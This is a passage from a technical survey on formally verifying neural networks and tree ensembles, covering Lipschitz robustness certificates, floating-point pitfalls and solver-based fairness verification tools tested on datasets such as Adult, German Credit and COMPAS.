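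The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a written specification. The proof covers both stages of the program, showing that the computed constants are true upper bounds and that, whenever the program certifies an output, every input within ε of one that produced it gets the same class. The proof takes a few standard facts about matrices and vectors as axioms. The certifier uses exact fractions, so its own calculations have no rounding errors.

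| Images | Hidden neurons | ε | Accuracy | Certified | Correct and certified | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,024 | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,664 | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The share of outputs that the verified program certifies is at most 0.3 percentage points below the unverified program's. Once the Lipschitz constants are known, checking an output takes about 8 milliseconds, regardless of network size. The specification covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

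### When the network itself rounds

The Dafny proof assumes that the network also computes with exact numbers, but real networks round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether the bound is loose enough to cover the rounding error. On the three networks in the table, certificates failed only at distances of about two millionths or less, and the search found no failures among certified test images at the usual ε.

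The result changes if an attacker chooses the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled this in the output layer. The cancellation is nearly perfect in exact arithmetic but leaves large rounding errors when the network actually runs. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within ε that the network classified differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

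Murray's own certifier requires the lead to exceed Lε plus a bound on the rounding error. With 32-bit numbers, this extra term lowered the share of digits both classified correctly and certified from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, the share of images fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measuring the network's actual rounding errors in advance raised it to 27.52%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing. Murray also replaced the exact fractions with 64-bit arithmetic that tracks its own error, which cut the 19-hour calculation to 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the program is unverified. So neither certifier has both verified code and a guarantee that covers the network's rounding.

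### Networks with billions of parameters

Most recent work builds a small Lipschitz constant into the architecture. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so its spectral norm is 1. A network of any depth made of such layers has a constant of 1. The gap between two scores can still change √2 times as fast as the input, because one score can rise while the other falls.

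Ordinary training steps would destroy the orthogonality. To preserve it, developers can penalise departures from it, compute each matrix with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, or move the weights only along the surface of orthogonal matrices. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the last approach. It also replaces convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts of the image features, and ReLU with absolute values, which don't shrink changes to zero when an input is negative.

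| Images | Parameters | ε | Accuracy | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.141 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 0.424 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 0.141 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 0.141 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At ε = 0.141, the certified share for CIFAR-10 has risen from 58.4% in 2021 to 81.7%. BRONet, a 2025 network with 68 million parameters, had already reached 78.3%. Both BRONet and the network that reached 81.7% were trained on extra images from a generative model. On ImageNet, increasing LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added only about one percentage point at either distance.

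These distances are small. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.141 equals a change of 36 brightness levels out of 255 in one colour value of one pixel, or about two-thirds of a level in every value at once.

The certificates also depend on the matrices being orthogonal. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers and approximate updates, and fully restores orthogonality only once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant is then only as reliable as the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

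They also point out that standard attention layers, which most language models use, have no Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. Researchers have designed substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

### Comparison with solver-based proofs

VHAGaR and the interleaved encoding handled networks of roughly 2,000 and 6,000 neurons. The Lipschitz method scales to far larger ones because it needs only one norm per layer, regardless of which ReLUs are active.

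The two kinds of guarantee can be compared directly for some alterations. Changing every pixel of a digit by up to 0.05 moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, which is within the ε of 1.58 that Leino and colleagues used. Their network gave a correct and certified answer for 62.8% of test digits. Against the same alteration, VHAGaR's guarantee for its largest network covers only digits with margins above a quarter of the highest possible.

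Other alterations are too large for the Lipschitz method. Blackening a white 3-by-3 square changes only nine pixels but moves the image by a distance of 3, nearly twice that ε. VHAGaR analyzed this alteration quickly because the other pixels stay the same.

Solvers can also analyse networks not trained for verification. Unlike a solver's counterexample, a failed Lipschitz certificate doesn't show that a violation exists. On the CIFAR-10 network from the Dafny experiments, the certifier certified 46.1% of the test images and Murray's attacks found violations for 33.4%, leaving 20.5% undecided.

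## Proving that a protected attribute never changes a decision

In a fairness query, unlike a robustness query, the protected attribute can change between any two of its values while the other features stay equal or nearly equal. Both inputs still range over the whole feature space. Researchers have run this query on dozens of small networks and found violations in nearly all the ordinarily trained ones.

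### One large change and no small ones

Lipschitz bounds are almost useless here because switching sex usually changes two zero-or-one inputs, which moves the input a distance of √2, or about 1.41. That is ten times the distance of 0.141 used for most of the certificates for the large image networks in the previous section. A solver, however, benefits from the inputs that stay the same. If a network has 40 inputs and two of them encode sex, an exact-match query needs a product network with 42 inputs, not 80, because the two copies share the other 38.

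Suppose a lender's network has a single neuron and approves a loan when its output is above zero:

output = ReLU(n − 0.2s − 0.5)

Here n is income, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and s is 0 for men and 1 for women. The network approves men with incomes above 0.5 and women with incomes above 0.7. Every income above 0.5 and up to 0.7 is a violation.

### Fairify: smaller regions, smaller networks

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, made this query practical for networks that people had already trained. Their tool works in three steps:

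1. It cuts the range of each large feature into intervals and treats every combination of intervals as a separate problem.
2. For each part, it removes the neurons that are always off there.
3. It gives two copies of the reduced network to the SMT solver Z3, which looks for two people who differ only in the protected attribute and get different decisions.

Fairify can safely split the input space in an exact-match query because both members of a pair have the same income, age and so on, so they fall in the same part. If a query allows a feature to differ, Fairify doesn't split that feature's range, since a split could separate the pair.

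Fairify uses interval arithmetic to find neurons that are always off. It gets a neuron's highest possible sum by multiplying positive weights by the upper limits of their inputs and negative weights by the lower limits. For the lender's network, in the part where income runs from 0 to 0.5, the highest sum is 0.5 − 0.2 × 0 − 0.5 = 0, so the neuron never turns on. The output is therefore constant in that part, and sex cannot change any decision there. In the other part, the solver might return an income of 0.6, at which the network approves a man and refuses a woman. One such pair is enough to show that the whole network is unfair, whereas proving it fair requires a proof for every part.

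If Z3 does not finish checking a part of the input space within 100 seconds, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and also removes neurons that stayed off and look unlikely to turn on. Some of these neurons could still turn on for other inputs, so a proof about the pruned network may not hold for the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead, and they measured no loss of accuracy. But each part has its own pruned copy, so the deployed program would have to send every applicant to the copy for their part.

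*Fairify* tested 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, 16 of them from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share models. Twelve used the Adult data, five used German Credit, and eight used Bank Marketing, a record of some 45,000 contacts by a Portuguese bank, to predict who will open a term deposit. Z3 alone decided one network in 30 hours, and partitioning without pruning did no better. Fairify decided 19 in 30 minutes each. With smaller parts and an hour each, it decided three of the other six. All 22 answers were counterexamples. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), one of several later papers to draw a lesson from these results, points out that a verifier does not make an unfair network fairer.

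The results for individual parts are more varied. The table shows six networks after the 30-minute runs.

| Network | Protected attribute | Parts in total | Parts with a violation | Parts proved fair | Tried but undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, 35 neurons | Age | 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 |
| German Credit, 24 neurons | Sex | 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 |
| German Credit, 23 neurons | Sex | 201 | 195 | 6 | 0 |
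| Adult, 12 neurons | Race | 16,000 | 399 | 342 | 0 |
| Adult, 71 neurons | Race | 16,000 | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| Adult, 221 neurons | Race | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A developer of the first network knows exactly where age can change its decisions. For the Adult networks, Fairify reached less than 5% of the parts, so it showed that they are unfair but not how widespread the problem is. The German Credit network with only two bad parts is less impressive than it looks, because it may give nearly everyone the same answer, which would leave few places where sex could change the decision. It is 70.67% accurate, and a lender who called everyone a good risk would be right about 70% of the time.

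Biswas and Rajan also tried queries restricted to certain people, such as those with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, and queries that let another feature vary along with the protected attribute. They ran two rounds of each kind on all 25 networks. Fairify decided 86 of these 100 queries, each time with a counterexample, as before. Some of these failures are weak evidence of discrimination. For example, one query counts two people of different races as similar even if their marital status also differs. A network can pass it only if marital status never affects anyone's decision, by the same chain of comparisons as with the $100 income steps.

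### CertiFair's verifier

Khedr and Shoukry built a sound and complete verifier that gives each feature its own tolerance. For exact-match fairness, the protected attribute's tolerance is as wide as its range, and the tolerance for every other feature is zero.

The tool builds a product network with an extra output that is 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise. A general-purpose verifier, PeregriNN, then searches for an input that makes this output 1. Like the mixed-integer solvers described earlier, it starts from a looser linear problem and tightens it until it finds a real violation or rules out every violation.

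Khedr and Shoukry divide the input space into one part for each combination of categorical values and report the percentage of parts that contain no violation. The table shows their results for networks trained in the usual way, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or 30 each for German Credit.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Parts proved fair, exact match | Parts proved fair, numerical features may differ slightly |
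|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55% | 1.77% | 6.40% |
| German Credit | 75.30% | 14.81% | 8.64% |
| COMPAS | 68.30% | 47.22% | 11.14% |
| Law School | 87.60% | 34.16% | 6.87% |

In the Adult row, the property holds in more parts when numerical features may also differ than when they must match exactly. Allowing more differences should make the property harder to satisfy, so the two queries must differ in some other way, perhaps in which attributes they protect. The percentages count parts, not people. A part fails if it contains a single violation, and every part counts equally, whether thousands of people belong to it or none. Fairness-aware training raised the exact-match figures to between 70% and 100%.

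In another experiment, Khedr and Shoukry trained four Adult networks to be fair around the training records. They then verified each network both locally, around those records, and over the whole input space, at tolerances from 0.03 to 0.1. Two networks passed every local check, but over the whole space they passed in only 66% and 57% of the parts. The local checks missed these violations because they lay far from any training record.

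They describe the time needed to train and certify a network as very reasonable, and the longest training run took under 20 minutes. But dividing by category could become a bottleneck, because each categorical feature multiplies the number of parts. Ten features with four values each give more than a million parts.

### Bounds for a learned similarity metric

Benussi and colleagues, who define fairness as a limit on how far the output can move between similar people, also built a verifier for it. To learn their similarity metric, they first fit a simple classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the other features. Its weights show the direction in which those features reveal the attribute, and the metric ignores any difference in that direction. Suppose there are two other features and the classifier gives them equal weight. If two people differ by d₁ in one feature and d₂ in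 the other, their distance is

|d₁ − d₂|/√2

Two people who differ by 0.3 in both features are at distance zero, so the network should treat them alike. If they differ by 0.3 in one feature and match in the other, they are about 0.21 apart.

The verifier encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, requires the two inputs to be within ε of each other, and maximises the gap between the outputs. It must account for the final sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability, because the same change in score moves a probability of 0.5 much further than a probability of 0.99. Robustness verifiers can usually skip the sigmoid because it does not affect which class wins. Benussi and colleagues enclose the sigmoid curve between straight segments, with an error of around 0.00001 for 32 grid points. They also replace the rounded set of similar pairs with a box that contains it. Both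 approximations can overestimate the maximum gap but never underestimate it.

The upper limit falls as the solver runs and, as with VHAGaR, is valid whenever the user stops the solver. Benussi and colleagues stopped it after 180 seconds, and in their tests most of the improvement came within the first 200 seconds.

Benussi and colleagues used Adult, German Credit, a dataset recording whether 30,000 people defaulted on their payments, and one for predicting violent crime rates in 1,993 places. Most of the networks had one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons. On the crime data, the method still gave non-trivial limits for two layers of 2,048 neurons after three minutes, although the limits grew with the size of the network. They think this is mostly because the solver had too little time. If they are right, a high limit on a large network is due more to the solver's short running time than to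 the network's behavior.

### Searching one path at a time

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) introduces PyFair, a tool whose method comes from software testing. PyFair runs a network on an ordinary input and records, for each ReLU it passes, the condition on the input that turned the neuron on or off. It then reverses one of these conditions and uses a solver to search for an input that meets the new combination. Each input found this way follows a new path through the network and produces more conditions to reverse, which PyFair stores in a queue.

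A simpler version, PyCT, starts from one person's record and varies only the protected attribute. PyFair applies the search to a product network, whose copies share every input except the protected attribute, so it can vary the whole profile. If the search empties its queue without finding a violation, and the encoding of the network is exact, no violation exists. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

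PyCT found violations in 23 of Fairify's 25 networks, including five that Fairify had left undecided after 30 minutes. The comparison favors PyCT, which ran for up to 17 hours and used 1,500 records as starting points. PyCT also found no violations in the German Credit network where Fairify had found them in two of 201 parts. Together, the two tools have found violations in 24 of the 25 networks. The exception is a German Credit network with 138 neurons and an accuracy of 69.33%, slightly lower than the accuracy of labeling everyone a good risk.

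Huang and colleagues also estimated each network's bias by sampling. In each of 100 rounds, they drew 100 records and changed the protected attribute at random. The estimate was 0% for four of the Bank Marketing networks, but Fairify and PyCT each found violations in all four.

PyFair checked 17 networks for several protected attributes at once and found violations in 15, taking from ten seconds to more than 11 hours. For the German Credit network that PyCT had missed, PyFair ended after about half an hour without finding a violation. Huang and colleagues are right not to call this a proof, because Fairify found counterexamples.

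One test of whether PyFair could prove fairness used the five German Credit networks with every weight leading out of the age input set to zero. The weights then make it obvious that age has no effect. PyFair proved this for two networks, one in 40 seconds and the other in almost exactly the 30-minute limit, and ran out of time on the other three. A verifier that tracks the difference between the two copies of the network would prove all five immediately, because that difference is zero from the first hidden layer onwards. PyFair instead has to follow every path that the rest of the network allows.

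PyFair also checked two methods that retrain a network on examples of its own discrimination. These methods had reduced the bias of a network trained on the Adult dataset, as estimated by sampling, from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%. PyFair still found a violation in each of the three retrained networks, after four to seven hours.

Proofs for ordinary networks do exist, as Athavale and colleagues showed for German Credit and, at very high confidence only, for COMPAS.

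### How many treatments one profile can receive

A counterexample shows that a protected attribute can matter, but not how much. A network that moves an applicant's score from 0.49 to 0.51 fails just as one that moves it from 0.02 to 0.98 does. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures severity by counting how many clearly different scores one person could receive when only their protected attributes change.

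A network is k-discriminant if, for some fixed profile, changing the protected values produces scores in k different bands. A profile is a set of values for all the features that are not protected, and the bands divide the scores from 0 to 1 into 20 intervals of width 0.05. For example, if five combinations of protected values give one profile scores of 0.12, 0.14, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.58, the scores fall into three bands, so k = 3 for that profile.

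The measure depends somewhat on where the bands begin. Scores of 0.149 and 0.151 fall in different bands, although they are much closer together than 0.151 and 0.199, which fall in the same one. Akash and colleagues write that a network whose scores never differ by more than 0.05 for the same profile is fair at every higher k, but such a network can still produce two bands, as the first pair shows. The count also doesn't measure whether the decision changes, since a profile might produce eight bands that are all above the cut-off for approval.

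Checking k formally requires one copy of the network for each treatment, which soon takes too much computation. The tool HyFair therefore uses a mixed-integer solver with two copies to find a first violation, then searches at random for profiles with a higher k. Simulated annealing was the best search method. It mostly accepts profiles that raise k, but sometimes accepts one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck. The resulting values of k are lower bounds, because the search may have missed a profile with a higher k.

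Akash and colleagues ran the search for four hours on 18 of Fairify's Adult and Bank Marketing networks. On six of the 12 Adult networks, it found profiles that reached all 20 bands. For such a person, the predicted probability of a high income can be below 0.05 or at least 0.95, depending only on protected attributes such as race and sex. The other Adult networks reached about 16 to 19 bands, and the Bank Marketing networks 6 to 9. The worst profiles are rare even among the violations. On one Adult network, runs found an average of 2,245 violations, of which only about four reached the maximum of 19 bands.

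HyFair's solver also found more violations than Fairify on 17 of 20 networks and was usually faster. On one network trained on the Adult dataset, it found its first violation in half a second, compared with about 80 seconds for Fairify.

HyFair's proofs are harder to trust. The paper excludes two Bank Marketing networks, with 318 and 145 neurons, from the search on the grounds that they are certified as fair. But in its own comparison, Fairify found violations in both, and so did PyCT. In the smaller network, Fairify's violations reached about five bands on average. Scores in five different bands must span more than 0.15, three times the tolerance HyFair supposedly certified. The solver had a 100-second limit, so it may have run out of time without finding a violation.

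### Features that stand in for the attribute

A network that does not take the protected attribute as an input can be shown to pass the exact-match test without a solver, because changing only that attribute cannot change the output. The network may still treat groups defined by that attribute very differently.

A lender's model might read only the postcode, approving everyone in the north of a town and refusing everyone in the south. If 90% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, the model approves 90% of one group and 20% of the other. Yet changing an applicant's recorded group never changes the decision, so the proof of fairness is correct. In an earlier version of their paper, Khedr and Shoukry point to discrimination in housing, criminal justice and education by systems that never explicitly used a sensitive attribute.

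This is a serious objection to treating the proof as conclusive evidence of fairness. The proof still has value, because many models use the protected attribute and, as the results above show, can depend on it strongly. But a developer who responds to a counterexample by deleting the attribute will get a proof and may not help anyone.

One reply is to change who counts as similar. Under the learned metric of Benussi and colleagues, people in the north and south could be at distance zero, because where they live mostly reveals their group. The lender's model would then fail. Benussi and colleagues trained all the networks in their certification tests without the protected features, but the certified limit on the change in output was still above 0.5 for every network once ε reached 0.25. They conclude that similar people could get opposite decisions.

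The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The limit is an upper bound, and perhaps no pair of people reaches it. The simpler metric also lets every unprotected feature change by ε, so a large limit may mean only that income and employment affect the output, as they should. The learned metric is a better test for features that stand in for the protected attribute. Setting ε to zero would make that test cleanest, because people could then differ only in the directions that reveal the attribute.

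Someone still has to supply the metric, and learning it requires records of the protected attribute, which a lender may not have. The classifier that Benussi and colleagues use can miss a stand-in for the attribute that depends on a complicated combination of features. The learned metric can also discount too much. If income is the only other feature and it helps to predict ethnicity, the metric ignores income altogether, so everyone is at distance zero and only a model that gives everyone the same score can pass perfectly. A solver can prove that a model respects a metric, but it can't settle the ethical and lending question of whether a lender may use income despite its link with ethnicity.

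The other reply is to define fairness causally. Fairness then depends on what the decision would have been if the same person had belonged to the other group, with all the effects that would have had on their life. Verification papers sometimes use similar words for something weaker. For example, Akash and colleagues call two records counterfactuals if they differ only in protected attributes, so attributes that group membership could have affected, such as postcode, stay the same.

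To check the causal version, a verifier needs a function g that gives a person's postcode from their group and their other circumstances, u. It would then compare the model's decisions at g(A, u) and g(B, u) for every u. If g is a small network, it can go in front of the two copies of the model, and the solver's task stays essentially the same.

Finding g is difficult because nobody observes the same person in both groups. In the imaginary town, let u be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and suppose that people in group A live in the north when u is below 0.9. If people in group B live there when u is below 0.2, switching groups would change the decision for 70% of people. If they live there when u is above 0.8, switching would change the decision for 90%. Both versions put 90% of group A and 20% of group B in the north, so nobody can tell which is right from data on where people live.

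Even a correct g would not settle which consequences of group membership a decision may reflect. Suppose women have longer employment gaps because they take more parental leave. A model that counts every gap against an applicant passes the exact-match test, while one that uses the applicant's sex to discount those gaps fails, although many people would consider the second model fairer.

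## Tree ensembles and logic-gate networks

Records about people usually come as tables, and many practitioners prefer decision trees to neural networks for tabular data. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which trees predict better on such data, and Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) add in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* that trees are especially common in finance. Trees are also easier to reason about because they divide the feature space into boxes and give every input in a box the same answer.

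### A loan model with three trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether income is below 300, and ends at a leaf that holds a number or a class. An ensemble combines the values of the leaves that an input reaches in many trees. Gradient-boosted trees add the numbers to get a score, and the sigmoid of the score is the probability of a favourable decision. Random forests average the numbers or take a majority vote of the classes.

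Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with a small boosted model for loan decisions. Its inputs are income (0 to 1,000), ethnic group (coded 0 to 4) and age (0 to 100).

- Tree 1 gives −0.02 to groups 2, 3 and 4. It gives groups 0 and 1 −0.17 if their income is below 300 and 0.85 otherwise.
- Tree 2 looks at ethnic group if income is below 600, giving 0.70 to groups 0 to 2 and 1.62 to groups 3 and 4. For higher incomes it gives −0.19 to people under 50 and 1.75 to everyone else.
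- Tree 3 gives 0.72 to people under 50 and −1.30 to everyone else.

The model approves a loan if the sum is above zero. A 40-year-old from group 1 with an income of 500 scores 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.72 = 2.27, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.91.

The trees have three, four and two leaves, so there are 24 combinations of paths. Half of them are impossible. For example, nobody can reach both the 1.75 leaf and the 0.72 leaf, because one requires an age of at least 50 and the other an age below 50. The remaining 12 combinations define 12 boxes, which together contain every possible applicant exactly once. The whole model therefore fits in a table of scores:

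| Age | Income | Groups 0 and 1 | Group 2 | Groups 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | Below 300 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
| Under 50 | 300 to 600 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
| Under 50 | 600 or more | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 50 or over | Below 300 | −0.77 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 50 or over | 300 to 600 | 0.25 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 50 or over | 600 or more | 1.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Exact-match fairness requires the sign to be constant within each row. The fourth and fifth rows fail, so ethnicity can change the decision for anyone aged 50 or over with an income below 600, and for no one else. This group covers about 30% of the feature space. A ReLU network cannot be tabulated this way, because its score still varies with the input after all the activation settings are fixed.

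### Why an ensemble is harder than a tree

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that checks a single tree's local robustness in time proportional to the tree's size. It computes the box of inputs that reach each leaf, measures the distance from the given input to each box, and takes the nearest leaf with a different class. Checking exact-match fairness over the whole feature space is not much harder. It only requires comparing every pair of leaves that give different classes. If the boxes of any such pair overlap in all the unprotected features, the tree is unfair, because two leaves never share an input and so only the protected attribute can separate them.

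The leaves in an ensemble interact, and checking even local robustness is NP-complete. Chen and colleagues credit this result to work from 2016. The 3-SAT translation used earlier for neural networks is even simpler with trees. Each clause becomes a small tree that returns 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, so the trees' outputs add up to the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

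If every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share a common point, which is not true of circles. Chen and colleagues use this property to show that for K trees with n leaves each and d features, the time for an exact check grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. With 50 trees of eight leaves each, n^K is about 10^45. For the same trees, (2Kn)^d is 640,000 with two features and above 10^37 with 13.

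Approximate answers take much less time to compute. For a robustly trained digit classifier with 200 trees, Chen and colleagues certified 78% of the test images against changes of up to 0.2 in every pixel. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for mixed-integer programming.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) extends this approach to pairs of inputs. It checks fairness by searching for two people who satisfy given constraints, such as differing only in sex, and whose scores are as far apart as possible. The search picks one leaf at a time and estimates how much the remaining trees could add by taking the highest leaf in each that is compatible with those already picked. In the loan model, this estimate starts at 3.32, although no applicant scores above 2.32. As with VHAGaR, a user who stops early still has an upper limit from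 the estimate and a lower limit from the best solution found so far.

### Conditions that a lender can read

A single verdict on a whole model is not very informative if nearly every model fails. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier solver-based method found only two of 40 models fair. The paper's own tool returns conditions under which the protected attribute cannot change the decision. For the loan model, a complete answer would be two conditions, "age below 50" and "income of 600 or more".

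The tool first finds the boxes where the decision might change, using an analysis the same group had developed for inputs that an attacker can alter. This analysis, from *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021), follows sets of inputs down a tree and records which leaves they can reach with and without the attacker's changes. The paper's example is a tree that splits at x₁ = 10, then at x₂ = 5 on the left and x₂ = 8 on the right, with an attacker who can change one feature by up to 1. An input with x₁ between 9 and 11 can cross the first split. This changes the class only if x₂ is between 5 and 8, because elsewhere the leaves on the two sides agree.

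For an ensemble, the analysis collects the risky regions of all the trees and checks whether the combined vote can change in each one. If the check is inconclusive, the analysis splits the region and checks the parts. Any region still undecided at the time limit counts as risky, so the analysis may overestimate the risk but never misses an input where the decision can change.

In 2021, Calzavara and colleagues used this analysis to test whether a good robustness result was just a lucky choice of test set. They call a classifier resilient at a test input if it is robust there and no attack can change its decision at any neighbouring input. The same analysis can turn an existing ensemble into a globally robust classifier like the one by Leino and colleagues, but without retraining, by making the ensemble abstain in every risky region.

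For fairness, the "attacker" can set the protected attribute to any value but change nothing else. The 2022 tool then searches for conditions that avoid all the risky boxes. It starts with single comparisons and joins those that don't avoid every box into longer conditions. Suppose one risky box covers x₁ from 1 to 5 and x₂ from 3 to 8, and another covers x₁ from 4 to 7 and x₂ from 2 to 6. The condition x₁ > 7 avoids both. The condition x₁ > 5 avoids only the first and x₂ > 6 only the second, but requiring both x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 6 avoids both boxes. If the tool runs to the end, its conditions cover everything outside the risky boxes, and each condition it has found is still correct if it stops early.

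Calzavara and colleagues tested random forests with 5 to 13 trees of depth five or six, with sex as the protected attribute. They used the Adult and German Credit datasets and a set of 166,842 health records. They stopped the search at conditions with six comparisons. The table shows results for the largest forests.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Test records without a fairness proof | Random inputs without a fairness proof | Time |
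|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.0% | 0.6% | 23.5% | About 30 minutes |
| German Credit | 73.0% | 41.5% | 57.1% | 5 minutes |
| Health | 81.0% | 2.0% | 25.9% | 13 seconds |

The Adult forest's predictions could depend on sex for almost a quarter of the feature space but for fewer than one in 150 people in the test set. Random inputs combine ages, jobs and family circumstances in ways that are rare among real people, so the share of the feature space affected can differ greatly from the share of people affected. Both columns are upper limits, because a model may be fair on some inputs for which fairness was not proved.

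A person could read enough of these conditions to learn something useful. The ten most important ones cover about 90% of the test records for Adult and Health, and 20 cover about 80% for German Credit. For Adult, however, the top 20 cover only about 30% of random inputs. The top condition for German Credit applies to people with no checking account, a known savings balance and no other instalment plans. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that savings give the model enough information about these applicants. The proof doesn't establish that explanation, because the condition would also hold if the forest classified all of them as good risks without using their savings.

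The running time grows exponentially with the number of different comparisons in the forest, and 13 trees is a small ensemble by commercial standards.

### From pairs of boxes to a share of the feature space

BoxQTE, the tool by Zhao and colleagues, measures how much of the feature space violates the one-sided confidence condition. It encodes two copies of the ensemble for the SMT solver Z3, with variables for the two inputs and for the leaf each input reaches in every tree. Z3 searches for two similar inputs that have different classes, where the first input's confidence is above the threshold. The leaves in the solution identify two boxes, and simple arithmetic then gives all the inputs in the first box that violate the condition because of a similar input in the second.

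In the loan model, with a threshold of 0.8 and a tolerance of 5 for both income and age, a confidence above 0.8 requires an approval score above 1.386, which leaves three boxes. One contains people under 50 from groups 0 and 1 with incomes from 300 to 600. The solver might pair it with the box of group 2 applicants aged 50 or over with incomes below 600, whom the model refuses. BoxQTE widens the second box by the tolerance, so that its ages start at 45, and intersects it with the first. Everyone aged 45 to 49 in the first box is therefore a violation. This single solver answer covers a whole region, so BoxQTE excludes the pair and queries the solver for another.

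BoxQTE can also give, at any point in its run, lower and upper limits on the share of confident inputs that are fair. The confident box for groups 3 and 4 contains half of all the confident inputs, and 10% of it violates the condition. Once the tool has checked that box and set aside the low-confidence ones, the limits are 45% and 95%. Checking the box for groups 0 and 1 narrows them to 67.5% and 92.5%, and checking the last box brings both to 91.2%. The gap between the limits always equals the share of confident inputs not yet checked, so BoxQTE starts with the largest boxes.

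Zhao and colleagues trained boosted models with 50 trees of depth three on five datasets. The table shows their results for exact-match fairness without a confidence threshold. The last column gives the most violations that any of four fairness-testing tools found in an hour.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Fair share of feature space | Time to compute the share | Violations found by the best tester |
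|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | Age | 91.83% | 102 seconds | 155,892 |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 97.15% | 34 seconds | 15,754 |
| German Credit | Sex | 97.81% | 31 seconds | 142,362 |
| COMPAS | Sex | 98.54% | 34 seconds | 3,793 |
| Adult | Age | 99.64% | 26 seconds | 94,328 |
| Law School | Ethnicity | 99.91% | 226 seconds | 18,481 |
| German Credit | Age | 99.96% | 27 seconds | 1,930 |
| Adult | Ethnicity | 100% | Under 0.1 seconds | 0 |
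| Adult | Sex | 100% | Under 0.1 seconds | 0 |
| Law School | Sex | 100% | Under 0.1 seconds | 0 |

The three perfect results took so little time that the trees probably never split on the attribute. The Adult model may still depend on sex indirectly, since the data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife.

On the Law School model, two of the four testers found no violations for ethnicity in an hour, although BoxQTE shows that they exist. Once BoxQTE has found the violating regions, it can draw as many examples from them as a developer wants. On the German Credit model for age, it produced 999,987 examples in 32 seconds. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the testers only run the model, while BoxQTE needs access to its trees.

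Zhao and colleagues also compared BoxQTE with an older method developed for neural networks. The older method uses a solver to check whether a region contains any violation, splits the region in two if so, and repeats. For exact-match fairness, its best version finished nine of ten problems within ten minutes and was faster than BoxQTE on three. When numerical features could differ by up to 10% of their range, BoxQTE finished all 15 problems, while no version of the older method finished any. The chain argument shows that, without a confidence threshold, any model that responds to a continuous feature fails this test, so only the size of the failure is informative.

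Three of the 15 problems, all on the Law School data, took more than nine of the ten minutes allowed. Zhao and colleagues expect larger ensembles to be difficult, because the number of boxes generally grows exponentially with the number of trees.

### Counting by sampling

Naik and colleagues use estimation to handle larger ensembles. Their tool, XCount, divides the feature space into cells along every threshold in the trees and estimates the number of cells in which changing a chosen feature can move the score by more than a set amount. For each permitted change of that feature, it builds a decision diagram, a compact graph from which it can count and sample the affected cells. The same cell can appear in several diagrams, so adding their counts would count some cells more than once. XCount instead keeps a random sample of cells, removes any that appear in the next diagram before sampling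 from it, and divides the size of the final sample by the sampling rate. In the experiments, the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

On ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of three to six, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory each. The next best tool, an exact counter, solved 721. These results measure speed rather than fairness, because Naik and colleagues mostly chose the features at random and included datasets of images and particle physics. They also tested only small changes, in which the chosen feature could cross only one threshold.

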